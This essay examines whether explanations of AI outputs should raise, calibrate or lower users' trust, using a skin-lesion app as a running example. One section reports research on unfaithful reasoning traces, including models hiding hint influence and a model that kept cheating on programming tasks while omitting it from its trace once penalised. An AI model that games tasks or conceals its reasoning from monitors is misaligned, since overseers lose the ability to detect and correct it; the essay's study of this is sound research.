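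The only feature among the best predictors of both was how closely the explanation tied its answer to evidence in the question. When explanations cited specific clues, teams abandoned wrong first answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Agents that cited clues may also have been better at trivia.

An explanation may both inform and persuade. In the experiments by Kim and by Palod, supporting reasons raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, so they may have contained some useful information. But they also raised acceptance of wrong answers, except in the groups that saw traces or their summaries. Of the alternatives, sources have the best evidence so far. The evidence for two-sided explanations comes from small groups, the evidence for matched wording from a simulation, and the evidence for contradictions from three questions.

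### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments were short. Participants spent a median of 15 minutes on Kim and colleagues' questions and an average of 34 minutes on the skin lesions. Few people had time to form habits, such as skipping explanations that had never been useful.

The stakes were low as well. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75 regardless of how well they answered, and the top 10% of people who rated skin lesions could earn an extra £1.50. If their own health were at stake, people might read more carefully, or they might be so relieved by the word "harmless" that they stop reading.

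The systems were also wrong unusually often. Theta and the exam solver both failed on half the questions, which gave researchers enough errors to study and participants good reason to stay alert. People who use a system that is right 95% of the time see far fewer errors and may stop looking for them. Accepting more of its answers would usually help them, as the calculation for a more accurate Theta shows, but they could find the few wrong answers harder to catch.

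Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments with more capable ones. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and contradict itself less when it makes one. If so, people would have less warning from contradictions, which seem to have helped participants reject some of Theta's wrong answers. We cannot know from experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o whether sources, two-sided arguments or honest statements of doubt would compensate for that loss.

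## Does an explanation build trust or make it unnecessary?

According to Simmel and Luhmann, people need trust because they do not know enough to be certain. An explanation tells them more, so it should reduce their need for trust, and a complete explanation would remove it. Yet developers and governments usually offer explanations to build trust. In a September 2024 policy on its own use of AI, for example, the Australian government noted that public trust was low and recommended making AI explainable to raise it. The philosopher Sam Baron mentions this policy in an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025).

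How an explanation affects trust depends on what it tells people. An account of how the developers tested the skin app may give the woman reason to trust it. If written reasons taught her enough about moles to judge her own, she could check the app's verdict and would no longer need to trust it. A note that the app often fails on blurred photographs may give her a new reason to doubt it.

### Does an explanation justify checking less?

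In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) ask when an explanation gives a physician grounds to trust a medical AI. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. A physician monitors an AI when, for example, she compares its diagnosis with her own or discusses it with a colleague. Their definition rivals the one of trust as an expectation, because it makes trust partly a matter of what people do.

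For their best kind of trust, the physician must check the AI less because she believes it is trustworthy. She must also have good reason for this belief, and the AI's trustworthiness must have caused it. The table describes their four typical physicians.

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy | A trained physician who has often used the AI and knows its errors | A careful physician who thinks the AI works well only under supervision |
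| Has no such belief | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used the AI |

On this account, an explanation fosters trust only if it helps move physicians into the top left cell. Ferrario and Loi doubt that it can. Testers can find out how reliable an AI is without any explanation, by comparing its answers with known diagnoses. If an opaque model has succeeded in many varied cases and an explainable one has only passed a few small tests, physicians have no good reason to check the explainable one less. Explanations may help developers find and repair faults, but the improved model's test results, not the explanations, justify trust in it.

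Ferrario and Loi also point out that a physician who uses an explanation to examine a suspicious output is monitoring the AI. By their definition, she trusts it less, even if she uses it better. Some physicians may check less because they have seen explanations, but Ferrario and Loi think this would be a mistake.

The point about monitoring holds for a single case but not for a long series of cases. A physician who studies explanations for a month may learn that the AI goes wrong mainly when hair covers part of a lesion. She can then check those photographs closely and the others only briefly. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can increase trust in future cases only if the explanations have led developers to make the AI more reliable, and separate tests must confirm that improvement. But this physician only needs to know where the AI is already reliable. Their own example of well-founded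 trust is a physician who has identified the AI's error patterns and discussed its internal logic with the engineers, and explanations could help with both.

Tests can also miss serious problems. Researchers read Caruana's pneumonia model and found the dangerous rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. A team that looked for such rules and found none would have better grounds for trust than test results alone could give.

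Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about a patient's trust in a physician who uses an AI. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average than dermatologists with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. The AI's explanation then shows him that it highlighted pixels far from the lesion, so he decides to follow his own judgement. His patient has more reason to trust the dermatologist and the AI together because the dermatologist does not fully trust the AI.

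How much more reason there is to trust the physician and the system together depends on how often physicians are right to overrule the system. Ferrario and Loi suggest treating explainability as a rough sign that such a pair is reliable, since data on pairs are scarce. This seems optimistic, given the experiments in which explanations also led people to accept more wrong answers. The woman at home also has no dermatologist to check the highlighted pixels.

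### Which kinds of trust need an explanation?

Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability, although it is plausibly necessary for some kinds that are not appropriate for AI.

In the ABC interview, Baron starts with reliance. Doctors can measure how accurate a diagnostic system is, and whether it stays accurate for patients in other countries, without looking inside it. Baron imagines someone finding an alien device in a field that turns out to be very good at recommending recipes. She can reasonably keep using it even if nobody could explain it, even in principle.

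He thinks much the same about two moderate kinds of trust. One is the unquestioning attitude Nguyen described, which people already have towards many machines they do not understand. The other is giving a system authority to make decisions for them, as people do when they give a lawyer power of attorney. This second kind involves a predictive expectation that the system will do its job and a normative expectation that it ought to work as its makers promised. A driver has both expectations of a car under warranty.

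In stronger kinds of trust, people expect good will or moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend in this way to look after her cat needs some understanding of why the friend acts as she does. Baron accepts that people would need a similar understanding of an AI before they could reasonably trust it to act out of good will. But he thinks it is a mistake to trust current systems in this way, because they do not have the minds such trust would require.

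Baron's argument shows that people can have good grounds for trust without an explanation, but not that explanations add nothing. He says himself that they make it easier to rely on a system. How much they add depends on the other evidence. The owner of the alien device can taste every dinner, and a bad one does her little harm. The woman with the skin app has to rely on tests by doctors, which may not have included a spot like hers. If an explanation reveals that the app reacted to a shadow, she learns that its good record may not apply to this photograph.

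The philosopher Ning Fan objected that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron, whose claim covers only systems for which people have "a sound inductive basis". That condition is hard to meet, especially when a system has recently been updated. But where people can meet it, opacity alone does not seem a good reason to withhold trust. Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is not sufficient for trust. For example, someone may understand exactly how a simple model works and see that it performs poorly.

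People may also need explanations for reasons that have little to do with trust. Baron gives the example of Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, telling someone that she owes it money. If the agency can only say that an AI worked it out, she cannot challenge the debt. She needs a reason she can dispute, even if the AI is right 999 times in 1,000.

### Searching for something both people know

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that people may have to trust an AI system when nobody can find a useful explanation in the time available. In its hypothetical example, an engineer wants to explain a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. The engineer could compare this to getting second opinions, which the doctor already understands, but may start with mathematics and not think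 of the comparison before the consultation ends.

Their mathematical model treats explaining as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, one of which is new to the listener and needs explaining. The listener shares K of the other N − 1, but the explainer does not know which. At each step, the explainer tries a concept she has not tried before. As soon as she finds one that the listener knows, she can connect it to the new concept, and the explanation succeeds. The expected number of steps is

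N/(K + 1).

To see why, imagine the N − 1 concepts in a random order. The K shared concepts divide the unshared ones into K + 1 groups, which are equally long on average. If N = 100 and K = 9, there are 90 unshared concepts in ten groups averaging nine each, so the explainer can expect nine failures before she succeeds on the tenth step. If K = 1, there are 98 unshared concepts in two groups averaging 49 each, so she can expect to need 50 steps.

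In Truong and colleagues' formula, the first few shared concepts help the most. When N = 100, a second shared concept saves about 17 steps, while a tenth saves less than one and a half. They infer that explaining becomes much easier once shared knowledge passes a threshold, but the formula has no threshold.

Why would anyone stop while there are still concepts to try? Suppose a successful explanation is worth ten times the effort of one step, and the two people think every value of K from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The first concept then has a 1/2 chance of being shared. If it is not, they should suspect that they have less in common than they thought, so the chance for the second concept falls to 1/3. After n failures in a row, the chance is

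1/(n + 2).

After eight failures, the estimated chance that the next step succeeds is 1/10, which is only just worth the effort. After nine it is 1/11, so they should stop. But even if they shared nine concepts, there would be a 41% chance that their first nine attempts had missed them all. The explanation can therefore fail even when both people are honest, rational and eager to succeed.

This result depends on their not knowing K. If they knew that K was 9, each failure would leave fewer concepts to try, and the chance of success would rise from 9/99 to 9/98 and so on. Truong and colleagues find that people with a fairly precise estimate of K have reason to persist longer. But their rule, that people should stop whenever the next step is not worth taking on its own, can then be wrong. Suppose both people know that K is 1, and success is worth 60 steps. The first step has only a 1/99 chance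 of success, so it is not worth taking on its own. But the whole search takes 50 steps on average, so they should begin.

Some of the model's other assumptions make explaining easier than it really is. The explainer can move from any concept to any other, and the listener accepts every connection, however long. Another assumption makes explaining harder, because the explainer learns nothing about the listener except that one concept after another is unfamiliar. In practice, the explainer could ask questions. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining concepts, she could find a single shared concept among 99 in at most seven questions, instead of 50 steps on average. A language model can also generate questions, and it can use the wording of a user's own questions as evidence of what she knows.

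Truong and colleagues also conclude that AI systems become harder to explain as they know more, because N grows. This follows only if K stays about the same. If N rises from 100 to 1,000 and K from 9 to 99, the expected length of the search is still ten steps. A system that knows far more about medicine may also know far more of what its users know.

The model does not represent trust, so it cannot show that trust is inevitable. People who get no explanation can reject the answer, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, and the woman with the skin app can see a doctor. The model does support the weaker claim that anyone who wants to use an answer that nobody can explain in time needs some other ground for accepting it. Truong and colleagues suggest a record of reliable performance in a particular field, which is how people come to trust calculators.

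They still consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it cannot easily adapt it to a new problem or teach it to anyone else. But they think trust has one advantage, since people who accept only what they can connect to their existing knowledge may never learn things that do not fit it.

### Can an explanation give people more to worry about?

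Drawing on Luhmann, Esposito argues that information may not raise trust, because people who know more become aware of more possible harms and more they could do about them. Trusting then looks riskier, even if the experts are competent and their decisions transparent. She cites surveys in which people distrust doctors in general but trust their own. She suggests that people trust by habit and withhold trust when they explicitly recognise a risk.

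Suppose the app tells the woman that it is less accurate under yellow light. The app fails no more often than before, but instead of reading "harmless" and putting the phone away, she now looks at her bathroom lamp and has to decide whether to take another picture. In Luhmann's terms, the lamp has changed from a danger into a risk, because she may blame herself if she ignores it.

Her new doubt is useful if it leads her to retake the photograph by a window. A list of 30 general warnings might worry her just as much without helping her decide anything.

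Esposito was writing about society in general, and her argument does not show that explanations of AI usually lower trust. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, a warning about unstable predictions did not clearly lower trust. An explanation's effect on trust probably depends on what people expected. Someone who thought the app was always right will trust it less after learning its error rate, while someone who thought it was a toy may trust it more.

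### Explaining without opening the machine

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that people who hope to remove such doubts by looking inside the system confuse transparency with explanation. A system is transparent if people with enough skill and information can see what it does and why. An explanation is something the system or its makers communicate in response to a question, and it may leave the inside of the system as obscure as before.

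Esposito compares this with how people explain themselves. A colleague who says why she missed a meeting restates what happened in terms the listener can understand, question or dispute, without describing her neurons or revealing all her thoughts. Esposito thinks AI systems can do the same after they have produced a result, using words, pictures or examples suited to the person who asks. Developers would then not have to make a system simpler, and perhaps less accurate, to explain it. She accepts that the information in the explanation will usually differ from what the machine used.

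This is a good account of how an explanation can make sense to someone, but it is less helpful about when an explanation gives grounds for trust. We expect a loan officer's stated reasons to be the ones that moved him, even though we do not ask how his brain works. If he rejects an applicant because of her accent but tells her it was her income, she may understand the explanation, and her income may in fact be low. She would still be wrong to predict that he will approve the next applicant who has the same accent and earns more. Esposito herself warns that a successful explanation does not ensure that people will use the machine's results well.

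Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* applies this distinction to algorithms and reports the criticism that methods for explaining opaque models after the fact merely rationalise their decisions. A rationalisation may still contain a normative reason. If the app's text mentions a regular edge, and the woman's spot has one, this is some evidence that the spot is harmless, even if the classifier didn't use the edge. But the text helps her predict the app's next verdict only if the edge influenced this one.

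### What makes the explanation itself trustworthy?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a system reached its output. People cannot judge faithfulness by whether the explanation sounds right. Atf and Lewis note that a simpler model built to explain a system may not reflect that system's computations, even if the two make the same predictions.

Pictures can mislead in a similar way. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and his colleagues replaced the learned settings of image classifiers with random ones. Some methods for highlighting important pixels then produced very different pictures, as they should, but others produced almost the same ones because they mostly traced edges in the photograph. If the skin app used such a method, it could colour the edge of the woman's spot convincingly even if its classifier were no more accurate than chance.

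Researchers often test the faithfulness of a language model's explanations by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A, or suggested an answer in the question itself. The models often changed their answers to match and gave other reasons for them. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported these biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

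Yanda Chen and his colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They added hints, such as a remark that a professor had suggested a certain answer, and selected cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, expected answers with longer explanations to be right more often.

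Another Anthropic team looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method of adding six and nine and carrying the one. Anyone can use that method to check the sum, so the explanation makes it unnecessary to trust the answer. But because the model computed the sum differently, the explanation would be of little help in predicting which sums it gets wrong.

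Later work was more encouraging. METR argued in August 2025 that the hints in such tests were often so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it, the trace almost always showed this. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitors that could read a model's reasoning usually detected bad behaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Traces therefore seem to be better evidence of steps that a model has to work out in writing than of small influences on its answer. A trace that omits something can still be useful, but readers can't assume that it is complete.

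Training can also make traces less faithful. In another OpenAI experiment from 2025, researchers penalised a model when its trace revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. To a user who saw only the cleaner traces, the model would have seemed more trustworthy when it was actually less so.

Developers can test an explanation by changing the feature it cites. If the app attributes a verdict to a regular edge, they can make the edge ragged in the photograph and see whether the verdict changes. They can also compare several explanation methods. Agreement between the methods is a good sign, but it is weak evidence if they share a fault.

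The woman cannot run most of these tests, so an explanation often gives her a second thing to trust. How much it helps depends on what she can check for herself. She can look at her arm if the explanation mentions a regular edge, but she also has to trust the explanation if it mentions "texture patterns typical of benign lesions".

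## Should explanations aim to raise, calibrate or lower trust?

The woman with the skin app can check only part of any explanation it gives her, so its developers' aim in writing the explanation matters a great deal. They could try to make her trust the verdict more, match her trust to the app's performance, or make her more suspicious. They could also disregard trust and consider only whether the explanation helps her look after her skin.

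### The case for raising trust

A good system can't help people who ignore it. Suppose the app labels a spot on a man's skin suspicious, and he does nothing because he doesn't take skin apps seriously. If the spot is a melanoma, he may die because he didn't trust the app. An explanation that persuaded him to see a doctor could save his life.

Trust also gives people more options. *Why We Need a History of Trust* quotes Luhmann's remark that trust, by reducing complexity, "discloses possibilities for action" that people would otherwise find unattractive. Someone who lives three hours from the nearest dermatologist and trusts no app can either make the trip for every new spot or leave them all unchecked. If she trusts a good app, she can photograph each spot and travel only when the result worries her.

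Developers have long aimed to raise users' trust. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues trace this aim to the recommendation programs of around 2000, which their builders understood but the public did not. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues tested which explanations made people more willing to accept a program's recommendations. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney wrote in 2005 that users have to trust a system's recommendations to benefit from them. Later researchers described a way to raise users' trust in an automatic heating system until the users stopped interfering with it.

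In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the assumption behind such work the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder here is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. They quote twelve papers that more or less assert the hypothesis and five that hedge it or refer only to appropriate trust.

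Kästner and colleagues warn against assuming that the hypothesis holds in general. Some experiments found that explanations raise trust, but René Kizilcec found that too much information eroded it, and Andrea Papenmeier and her colleagues found that explanations either made no difference or reduced it. Kästner and colleagues also cite healthcare workers who did not find automated shift schedules any fairer when they came with an explanation. This is weaker evidence, because people's trust may change while their views on fairness stay the same.

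They suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust:

- The user already trusts the system as much as she can.
- The explanation reveals a fault in the system.
- The user cannot understand the explanation, or cannot use it to judge the system.

These guesses are plausible, but nobody had tested them at the time. An explanation that lowers a user's trust by revealing a fault helps her, although it may disappoint the company selling the system. Kästner and colleagues make a similar distinction between developers who simply want more people to use their product and a society that wants people to trust reliable technology as much as it deserves.

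The main objection to raising trust is that persuasion works for bad systems too. Suppose people follow a system only if they expect it to be right at least 90% of the time. They expect 85% from each of two systems, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. A reassuring paragraph about "advanced medical AI" raises both expectations to 95%. People start following both systems, so users of the good one gain and users of the bad one lose. Neither group can tell from the paragraph which system they have. The company with the worse system may also have more reason to write the paragraph, since it has no good test results to publish.

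Kästner and colleagues add that trust in a poor system may not last, because the system will sooner or later disappoint its users. Drivers will probably stop trusting a navigation app that sends them down closed roads. But users of a skin app may not discover a missed melanoma for years, and could keep trusting the app in the meantime.

A defender of raising trust could answer that developers should persuade people to use a system only if it has done well in tests. That seems right, but then developers could just publish the test results. And if they raise trust only where it is too low, they are calibrating it.

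### Calibration in practice

Google's People + AI Research group, or PAIR, publishes a guidebook for teams that design AI products. One of its chapters, Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, advises designers to help users know when to trust a prediction and when to use their own judgement. Much of its advice is concrete:

- Tell users what data the system has, so that they notice when they know something it does not. The woman may know that her spot has doubled in size since June, which the app cannot learn from one photograph.
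- Explain a surprising result straight after the action that caused it. A man who asks for restaurants and sees only Italian ones will be less puzzled if the app mentions that it searched within one block and he is standing in Little Italy.
- Show examples of images that the system tends to get wrong, as well as ones it gets right.
- If confidence scores appear as "high", "medium" or "low", make clear what the user should do in each case. Leave out detail that nobody would act on, such as the difference between 85.8% and 87%.

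Explanations should aim to calibrate trust because this means leading users to trust good systems more than bad ones. It also helps users who trust a system too much or too little.

The chapter does not always treat calibrating trust as the goal, however. Its first sentence calls explanations "critical for building trust", and one reason it gives for admitting that a prediction could be wrong is that users may rely on the product more in the long term. It suggests asking people in user tests what would increase their trust in a recommendation, but none of its sample questions would show whether they trusted the right recommendations. A team following this advice could raise everyone's trust and mistake that for calibration.

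Google PAIR also recommends using explanations to encourage more or less trust depending on the possible consequences. In its example, a navigation app tells a driver heading to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. The data is just as old, and the app just as accurate, when she drives to work, but having a flight to catch raises Coleman's threshold because she needs to be surer of arriving on time. It makes sense to warn her only when the warning could change her plans, as long as the app does not seem less accurate than it is.

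Calibration also faces three deeper difficulties.

**Knowing how often a system is right may not improve a person's decisions.** User A in the worked example knew this exactly and made no more correct decisions than user C, who overestimated it. Correcting an expectation is also useless if the person should do the same thing either way. If the woman needs to be 99.9% sure that a spot is harmless before staying at home, she should see a doctor whether the app's "harmless" verdicts are right 95% or 99% of the time. Designers would do better to start from her decision and ask what information could change it. This will usually be information about this spot, or spots like it, rather than an overall success rate.

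**The true success rate may be unknown.** Users send in kinds of photographs that the developers never tested, and they ask general-purpose assistants to do almost anything. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that people use large language models so far beyond the purposes they were trained for that traditional ideas of reliability break down. If a designer prints "95%" under a verdict on an untested kind of spot, users are supposed to match their trust to a made-up figure.

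Explanations can still aim to calibrate trust if they match it to the available evidence, even when nobody can say whether it also matches the system's actual performance. For example, an app could tell its user that its tests included very few spots under fingernails, so its error rate for them could be anywhere from very low to very high. If that range includes rates at which she ought to see a doctor, she has reason to go.

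**Normative expectations can't be calibrated to a success rate.** Suppose the app is accurate but its maker secretly sells the photographs. A user whose trust in the verdicts is perfectly calibrated still has every right to be angry. Google PAIR discusses a milder case, in which a navigation app surprises someone by knowing about an appointment in his calendar. It warns that such surprises can "erode trust", and it advises designers to explain where the data came from and let people opt out. The advice is good, but the better reason for it is that people are entitled to decide who reads their calendar, whether or not surprises reduce their trust.

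### What distrust can do that less trust cannot

Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right, and Peters and Visser say that overtrust in them is arguably a bigger problem than disuse. Designers could try to lower trust by showing users typical failures, a record of past performance or a list of limits. But if this only lowers trust in general, it also reduces useful reliance. Anyone who defends distrust therefore has to show that distrust does something that lower trust does not.

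Luhmann thought that distrust is more than the absence of trust, because it is another way of reducing complexity. People who trust act as if harm will not happen, and people who distrust act as if it will. For example, a man who distrusts his business partner keeps copies of the contracts and locks the drawer, and no longer has to imagine all the ways the partnership might go.

Distrust has drawbacks. The man has to prepare for the harm he expects and collect more information than someone who trusts, yet he accepts information from fewer people and so depends more on each of them. His partner may notice the locked drawer and become guarded too, which will look like proof that he was right to be distrustful. Nobody can live by distrust alone, either. Luhmann writes that someone with no trust at all could not even form a definite distrust of anything. Paaßen and colleagues make a related point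 about AI, that a physician who distrusts a system's diagnosis does so because she trusts her own experience. Someone who distrusts the skin app has to trust something else instead, and she may be worse off if that is a friend who says they have seen a lot of moles.

Peters and Visser base their case on a distinction that the organisational researchers Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies drew in 1998. Lewicki and his colleagues treated trust and distrust as two separate scales, whereas most theories treat them as opposite ends of one. Someone with low trust lacks hope and assurance, while someone with high distrust is sceptical, wary and watchful. A person can be high on both scales, pursuing the opportunities in a relationship while continuing to monitor its risks.

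Peters and Visser argue that users of imperfect AI need reasons to doubt particular outputs, and the wariness to look for those reasons. They define trust as a willingness to rely on AI despite risk and uncertainty. Trust in this sense protects people from under-using a system, but it does not help them notice when they should not rely on it.

Peters and Visser also think the distinction would improve experiments. The most frequently used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements, five of which are about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores for those five and add them to the rest, so a user who is both trusting and watchful gets a middling score, like someone with no opinion. If a new kind of explanation makes wrong answers easier to spot, users' trust scores might fall because they see more errors, rise because they feel able to check, or stay the same. Researchers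 who measured only trust could learn little from any of these results.

But the woman cannot have both high trust and high distrust in the same verdict. If she thinks it is 95% likely to be right, she thinks it is 5% likely to be wrong. Paaßen and colleagues give a more convincing example, in which a user trusts a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrusts it with others. The woman might likewise trust the app's verdicts on her forearm and distrust them under her fingernails, or trust the classifier and distrust the company. In each case she trusts one thing and distrusts another, and Lee and See's ideas of resolution and specificity already cover some of these cases.

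Those ideas leave out watchfulness, which is roughly the opposite of the unquestioning attitude Nguyen described. Watchfulness is worth measuring, whether or not we call it distrust.

The evidence that trust and distrust are separate is still thin. Peters and Visser cite a statistical analysis of the 12-statement questionnaire in which the trust and distrust items formed two groups. But people often respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever the topic, so the wording could account for part of the result. Peters and Visser also note that researchers have rarely tested the two-scale view, and that some studies that separated trust from distrust assumed the same causes for both.

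Psychologists have found some benefits of distrust. In a series of experiments, Ann-Christin Posten and Francesca Gino found that people in a distrustful state remembered more, and in one experiment, trusting people accepted more misinformation. However, the psychologist Ruth Mayo points out that distrust also makes people more likely to disbelieve correct information. She recommends that people pause and consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. She acknowledges that this helps only those who already know something about the subject, and the woman uses the app because she lacks that knowledge.

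### When a system works against the person it judges

Paaßen and colleagues defend distrust on different grounds. In their main example, a health insurer uses an AI system to estimate people's risk of future illness and raises their premiums or refuses to cover them. Although independent agencies have certified the system, a customer would probably distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues think she would be justified. The insurer makes money if the scores are too high, she knows little about how the system calculates them, and perhaps no machine should make such a decision.

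They call her attitude healthy distrust. They define distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI. This definition is broader than an active expectation of failure or harm. Because the distrust is directed at the use rather than the system, the same classifier could deserve trust on the woman's own phone and distrust at her insurer's office, even with the same error rate in both places.

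They connect this with Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. The insurer decides to use the system and so takes a risk. The customer had no say, so the system is a danger to her, just as a nuclear power station is to people across the border. Because Luhmann links trust to risks that people choose to take, Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to expect her to trust the system. On this view, an insurer that gives her a friendly explanation of her score is encouraging her to trust the system instead of giving her a choice about it.

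The example combines two complaints that should be separated. Paaßen and colleagues write that the insurer's incentive would justify her distrust even if the company did not overestimate risks. If she knows nothing else, the incentive is a good reason to suspect that the scores are too high. But if a thorough independent audit found them accurate, she ought to stop predicting that hers is too high. She could still object to an insurer scoring her at all, because that objection rests on a normative expectation, which an audit of accuracy cannot refute.

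Paaßen and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. Healthy distrust may keep people from using systems that would help them. Many people also lack the knowledge it requires, either of the technology or of the subject it is applied to. People with good reason to distrust a system may be unable to avoid it, for instance if their employer requires it or they need to apply for welfare. Regulation would help them more than a sceptical attitude.

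They answer the worry about lost benefits by saying that discrimination, data theft and surveillance have been common enough to make some delay worthwhile. This is a good answer for the insurer, whose customers lose little if it waits, but a poor one where dermatologists are scarce and an accurate app could find melanomas that nobody else will look for. The demand for caution should therefore depend on how much people would lose by waiting in each case.

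They also count reluctance as distrust even when people cannot put it into words, so it is not obvious when distrust is healthy. They test this by asking what the distrust is based on. The basis, for example experience of the diagnosis in question or reports of racist systems, should have some connection with what the technology does. This rules out mere dislike of computers but not distrust based on a false report, so people would still have to check their sources.

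An explanation of the customer's score, such as "your blood pressure added 12 points", would not reveal that the insurer profits from high scores. She would need to know who uses the score, what they gain from it and how she can contest it. This information might well lower her trust, but she should have it because it concerns her interests, even if her trust stays the same.

### Doing without a target for trust

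Davis and colleagues think researchers should stop judging explanations by trust. They think trust should grow as people use a system that proves reliable and helpful, and that an explanation designed to directly produce trust skips this process. They compare it to gaming a metric, because measured trust rises without any change in the system.

They propose to measure usefulness instead. Everyone in an experiment should do the same task with the system's help, and a random half should also see the explanation. If that half does better, the explanation is useful for that task. Where practical, researchers should also measure how well people and the system each do alone. If the system does best alone, perhaps people shouldn't be checking its answers.

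The task depends on who needs the explanation. Developers might have to work out whether a model made a particular mistake because of, say, a blurred image or too few training examples, and researchers could compare their answers with a list prepared in advance. Davis and colleagues also consider "imposed users", people who are subject to a system's decisions without having chosen the system, like the insurer's customer. Their task is to challenge a decision or find out what would change it, and an explanation can help them do this without affecting their trust.

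One of their examples shows how hard it is to infer trust from performance. In an experiment by Fumeng Yang and her colleagues, people identified trees from pictures of single leaves. With a classifier's help but no explanation, they did about as well as the classifier alone, which Davis and colleagues take as a sign of overtrust. But people who know nothing about leaves have no better option than to follow the classifier. More importantly, people who also saw explanations did better than the classifier alone, which is good evidence that the explanations were useful, however much people trusted the classifier.

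An explanation can be useful even if it only persuades people to follow the system. If the system is right nine times in ten, such an explanation can increase the number of correct answers people give, as the calculation for a more accurate version of Theta showed. Researchers who counted only correct answers would recommend it, and people would keep following the system if an update made it worse. They can guard against this by including enough of the system's wrong answers and reporting separately how people dealt with them. A small experiment can also easily miss a real benefit, so researchers should be careful about following Davis and colleagues, who treat the claim that an explanation is useful as refuted if the groups do not differ significantly.

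Kästner and colleagues would rather have developers work on trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. Working properly includes more than meeting the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. By this definition, a cancer detector can be trustworthy to an engineer who knows it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. This conflicts with the more usual definition of trustworthiness as a set of properties that a system has regardless of who is assessing it.

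They give practical and moral reasons for this priority. Developers control how a system works and what evidence they supply with it, but have little control over advertising, users' earlier experiences or what users' friends think of AI. If a court uses a system to assess defendants, a fair system will do less harm than a racist one, whether or not the judge trusts it.

Explanations matter here because they can give people justified beliefs about whether a system works properly. Kästner and colleagues present this as a theoretical claim, so the mixed experiments on trust do not count against it. But it depends on the explanations being accurate, which users can seldom check. Ferrario and Loi would point out that a test report could also justify these beliefs, and it could often do so better.

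One objection to Kästner and colleagues' advice is that people may not use a system even when it is trustworthy. They mention an elderly person who knows that a navigation system is reliable but still does not trust it. Their advice would not lead this person to use the system, and they accept that researchers should also study how to increase trust in systems that deserve it.

### Two users of the same app

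Suppose that among 1,000 ordinary spots the skin app calls harmless, one is a melanoma. For marks under fingernails that it calls harmless, the figure is 20 in 1,000, and for spots it calls suspicious, it is 100 in 1,000. Suppose also that missing a melanoma is 500 times as bad as wasting an afternoon at the doctor's. By Coleman's rule, people should then see a doctor if the chance of a melanoma is above 1/501, or about two in 1,000.

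Nadia and Tom should both see a doctor, but they stay at home, Nadia because she trusts the app too much and Tom because he trusts it too little. The app has labelled a dark streak under Nadia's thumbnail harmless, and she assumes that such labels are wrong once in 1,000 times. It has labelled a spot on Tom's back suspicious, but he thinks it labels nearly everything suspicious and puts the chance of a melanoma at one in 1,000.

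| Approach | What the developers do | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise trust | Add "Developed with leading dermatologists" to every verdict | Stays at home with fewer doubts | May see a doctor |
| Calibrate trust | Show the error rate for this kind of spot and verdict | Has good reason to see a doctor | Has good reason to see a doctor |
| Lower trust | Add "AI makes mistakes" to every verdict | May see a doctor | Has another excuse to ignore the app |
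| Measure usefulness | Test several screens and keep the one that leads to the best decisions | Benefits if the tests included nails | Benefits if the tests included people who doubt the app |
| Build for trustworthiness | Stop classifying nails until the app is better at it | Receives no false reassurance | Still needs a reason to believe the warning |

A message that moves everyone's trust in the same direction helps some users and harms others. The general warning also affects people with ordinary spots that the app has called harmless. If it sent 1,000 of them to a doctor, 999 would waste an afternoon to find one melanoma, which is too many if finding a melanoma justifies only 500 wasted afternoons.

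Calibration is better for both, but a user with an accurate expectation can still make a bad decision. Tom may learn that 100 in 1,000 suspicious spots are melanomas and conclude, correctly, that his probably isn't one. His expectation would match the app's performance, but he might still not see a doctor because he hasn't considered how much worse a missed melanoma would be than a lost afternoon. The app should therefore also tell him plainly to see a doctor. Developers who measured only whether his expectation was accurate would not notice if this advice were missing.

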